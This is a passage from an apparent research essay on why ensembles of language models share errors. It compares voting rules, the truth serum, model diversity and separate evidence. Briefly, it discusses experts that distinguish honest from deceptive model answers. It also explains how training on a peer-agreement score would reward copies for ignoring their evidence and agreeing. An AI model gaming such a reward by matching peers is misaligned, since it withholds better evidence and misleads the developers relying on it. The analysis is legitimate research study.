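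Most of these measurements come from exam questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that earlier research on AI forecasting measured models' accuracy but not whether they made the same errors.

### Testing votes and surprising answers

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested whether any way of combining models' answers could replace checking them. They used five models from three families, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, and took 25 answers per question from each, for a total of 125 votes. They compared a majority vote with votes weighted by confidence or predicted popularity, the single most confident answer, and the surprisingly popular rule. Across questions on reading comprehension, common sense, expert knowledge and future events, no method consistently beat the average single answer.

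The surprisingly popular rule did especially badly on 35 yes/no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The opposite of its answer was right 80% of the time. According to an appendix, the rule made large gains on the same test. Both may be true, because the paper reports an accuracy of only 5.7% on these questions, so a rule that was right 20% of the time would still be an improvement. The test's makers deliberately kept questions that leading models got wrong, which makes it unusually hard for any vote among models. On the other tests, the opposite of the rule's answer did no better than chance.

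The rule works only if a minority answers correctly and predicts that it will be outvoted, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that groups of models rarely contain such a minority. Their models predicted how other models would vote much better than they judged whether an answer was true, and a reciprocal score would have rewarded them for predicting the votes.

The forecasting test used 100 questions about events after the models' training data ended, and every method scored about 50%. This is weaker evidence against voting than it appears, because the individual models were also right only 49% to 53% of the time, and their prompts contained no news or research. If no model has any information about a question, voting can't beat chance, whether or not the models' errors are independent. A better test would give the models enough evidence to beat chance individually.

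Shuo Liu ran a similar test of the truth serum in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, in which four models judged 871 items of code review. Every version of the serum was about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote, but gave better-calibrated confidence, with a calibration error 21% to 32% lower than the vote's. Liu attributes the lower accuracy to shared training data and the better calibration to the serum's tendency to moderate overconfident judgments. The improvement in calibration may be the more useful result for someone who wants a probability. Liu used the serum only to combine answers, and did not train any model on it.

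### Choosing models that differ

Using models from different companies only partly reduces shared errors. Kim and colleagues' estimates for the larger leaderboard they studied imply that two models of average accuracy choose the same wrong answer about 54% of the time if they share a company and an architecture. If they share neither, the rate is about 40%, which is still three times the rate expected by chance.

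Choosing models by their measured behaviour may work better. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6. They collected each model's responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' responses compressed together than separately, since shared patterns make text compress better together. They adjusted for how often each character appeared, so that the measure reflected the order of the characters.

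The researchers next checked how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. On their scale, 0 means no more often than expected and 1 is the maximum. Scores averaged 0.167 for the most similar fifth of pairs and 0.086 for the most different fifth. Sorting the pairs by the meaning of their responses instead gave nearly equal averages, 0.141 and 0.139. A panel whose members express different opinions may therefore still make the same mistakes.

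Even the most different pairs scored above zero, on a scale that already adjusts for wrong answers that models in general tend to give. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a panel chosen this way gives better answers, let alone better training rewards.

Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, does little to change its answers. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues raised it from 0.7 to 1.0, a model's most common answer changed in only 2.9% of cases. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which collected forecasts from 15 models on 254 prediction-market questions, explains that a crowd benefits from weakly correlated errors, which widely spread estimates don't always have.

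Letting the models talk to each other can make their shared errors worse. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) studied groups of models with up to 9 billion parameters that exchanged views on factual claims. Some models came to agree confidently on false claims, and changing who could talk to whom made little difference. The paper suggests testing pairs of models on claims known to be false before putting them in a group.

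### Giving each copy different evidence

A developer who has only one good model could give each copy different articles to read. In the example, suppose three copies each have their own source that is right 70% of the time, and the sources' errors are independent. Each copy is still right 68% of the time, but their majority is right 76% of the time. If all three rely on one source, the majority is right just under 70% of the time, and adding more copies cannot raise that above 70%.

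The sources have to be independent, though, and ten news articles may all repeat one press release. Even with different articles, copies of one model still share the same memory and habits of reasoning from training.

Training on a peer score could also undo the benefit of separate evidence, because the copies would learn to ignore it. When the score is agreement minus chance agreement, copies that report honestly on separate articles score only 0.065, because their evidence often conflicts. If they ignored the articles and answered from memory, they would agree almost every time and score close to 0.5, even if their shared memory was wrong about half the questions. Separate evidence is safer when the developer only combines the answers, or rewards the copies for real outcomes. No one appears to have published a test of copies that are given separate evidence and trained on a peer score.

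### Using a weaker expert

Qiu and colleagues found that a smaller expert was often better at telling honest answers from deceptive ones, but that doesn't make it better at detecting shared mistakes. An expert without information about the copies' common source will treat one copy's answer as a very good predictor of another's, and will reward both. Its average scores are the 0.379 and 0.024 in the table.

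A better-informed expert might do more here. If it had already read the shared source, it could predict every copy's answer as well as anyone could, and seeing another copy's answer would not improve its prediction. The copies would then earn zero for repeating the source. The better model would no longer be penalized for accuracy, but it would also earn zero against the copies, since its answer would not help predict theirs either. It could earn a reward only if another peer had independent evidence about the truth.

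Qiu and colleagues' comparisons of honest and deceptive models don't show which kind of expert would do better with a panel that shares an honest mistake.

### Where agreement still helps

Agreement between different models is useful when they make different errors and their wrong answers rarely coincide. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of models chose among 12 candidate solutions that one strong model had written for each AIME problem. The panel chose correctly 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for taking the most common answer among the 12 and 30% for a single model acting as judge. The panel found a correct solution whenever the candidates included one. The paper attributes this success to the panel members' errors being less correlated than those of a single model.

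Mathematics suits this method because a wrong calculation can produce any number. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when the majority was wrong on AIME problems, the most common wrong answer made up 20% to 63% of the wrong responses. On the MATH test, it made up 65% to 87%, so wrong answers can coincide even in mathematics.

For yes/no forecasts, the value of agreement depends almost entirely on which models agree. In the example, two copies that give the same answer are right 70% of the time, compared with 68% for one copy alone. When a copy and the better model give the same answer, they are right 89% of the time. This agreement is strong evidence because the better model uses a separate source, but rewarding agreement would train it to stop using that source.

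Agreement can also help a developer decide what to check. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using models' predictions of consensus to flag questions on which the models may share a mistake, then searching for evidence or asking a person. The developer doesn't need to assume that the panel is right. No model is rewarded for matching the others, so none has an incentive to withhold better evidence.
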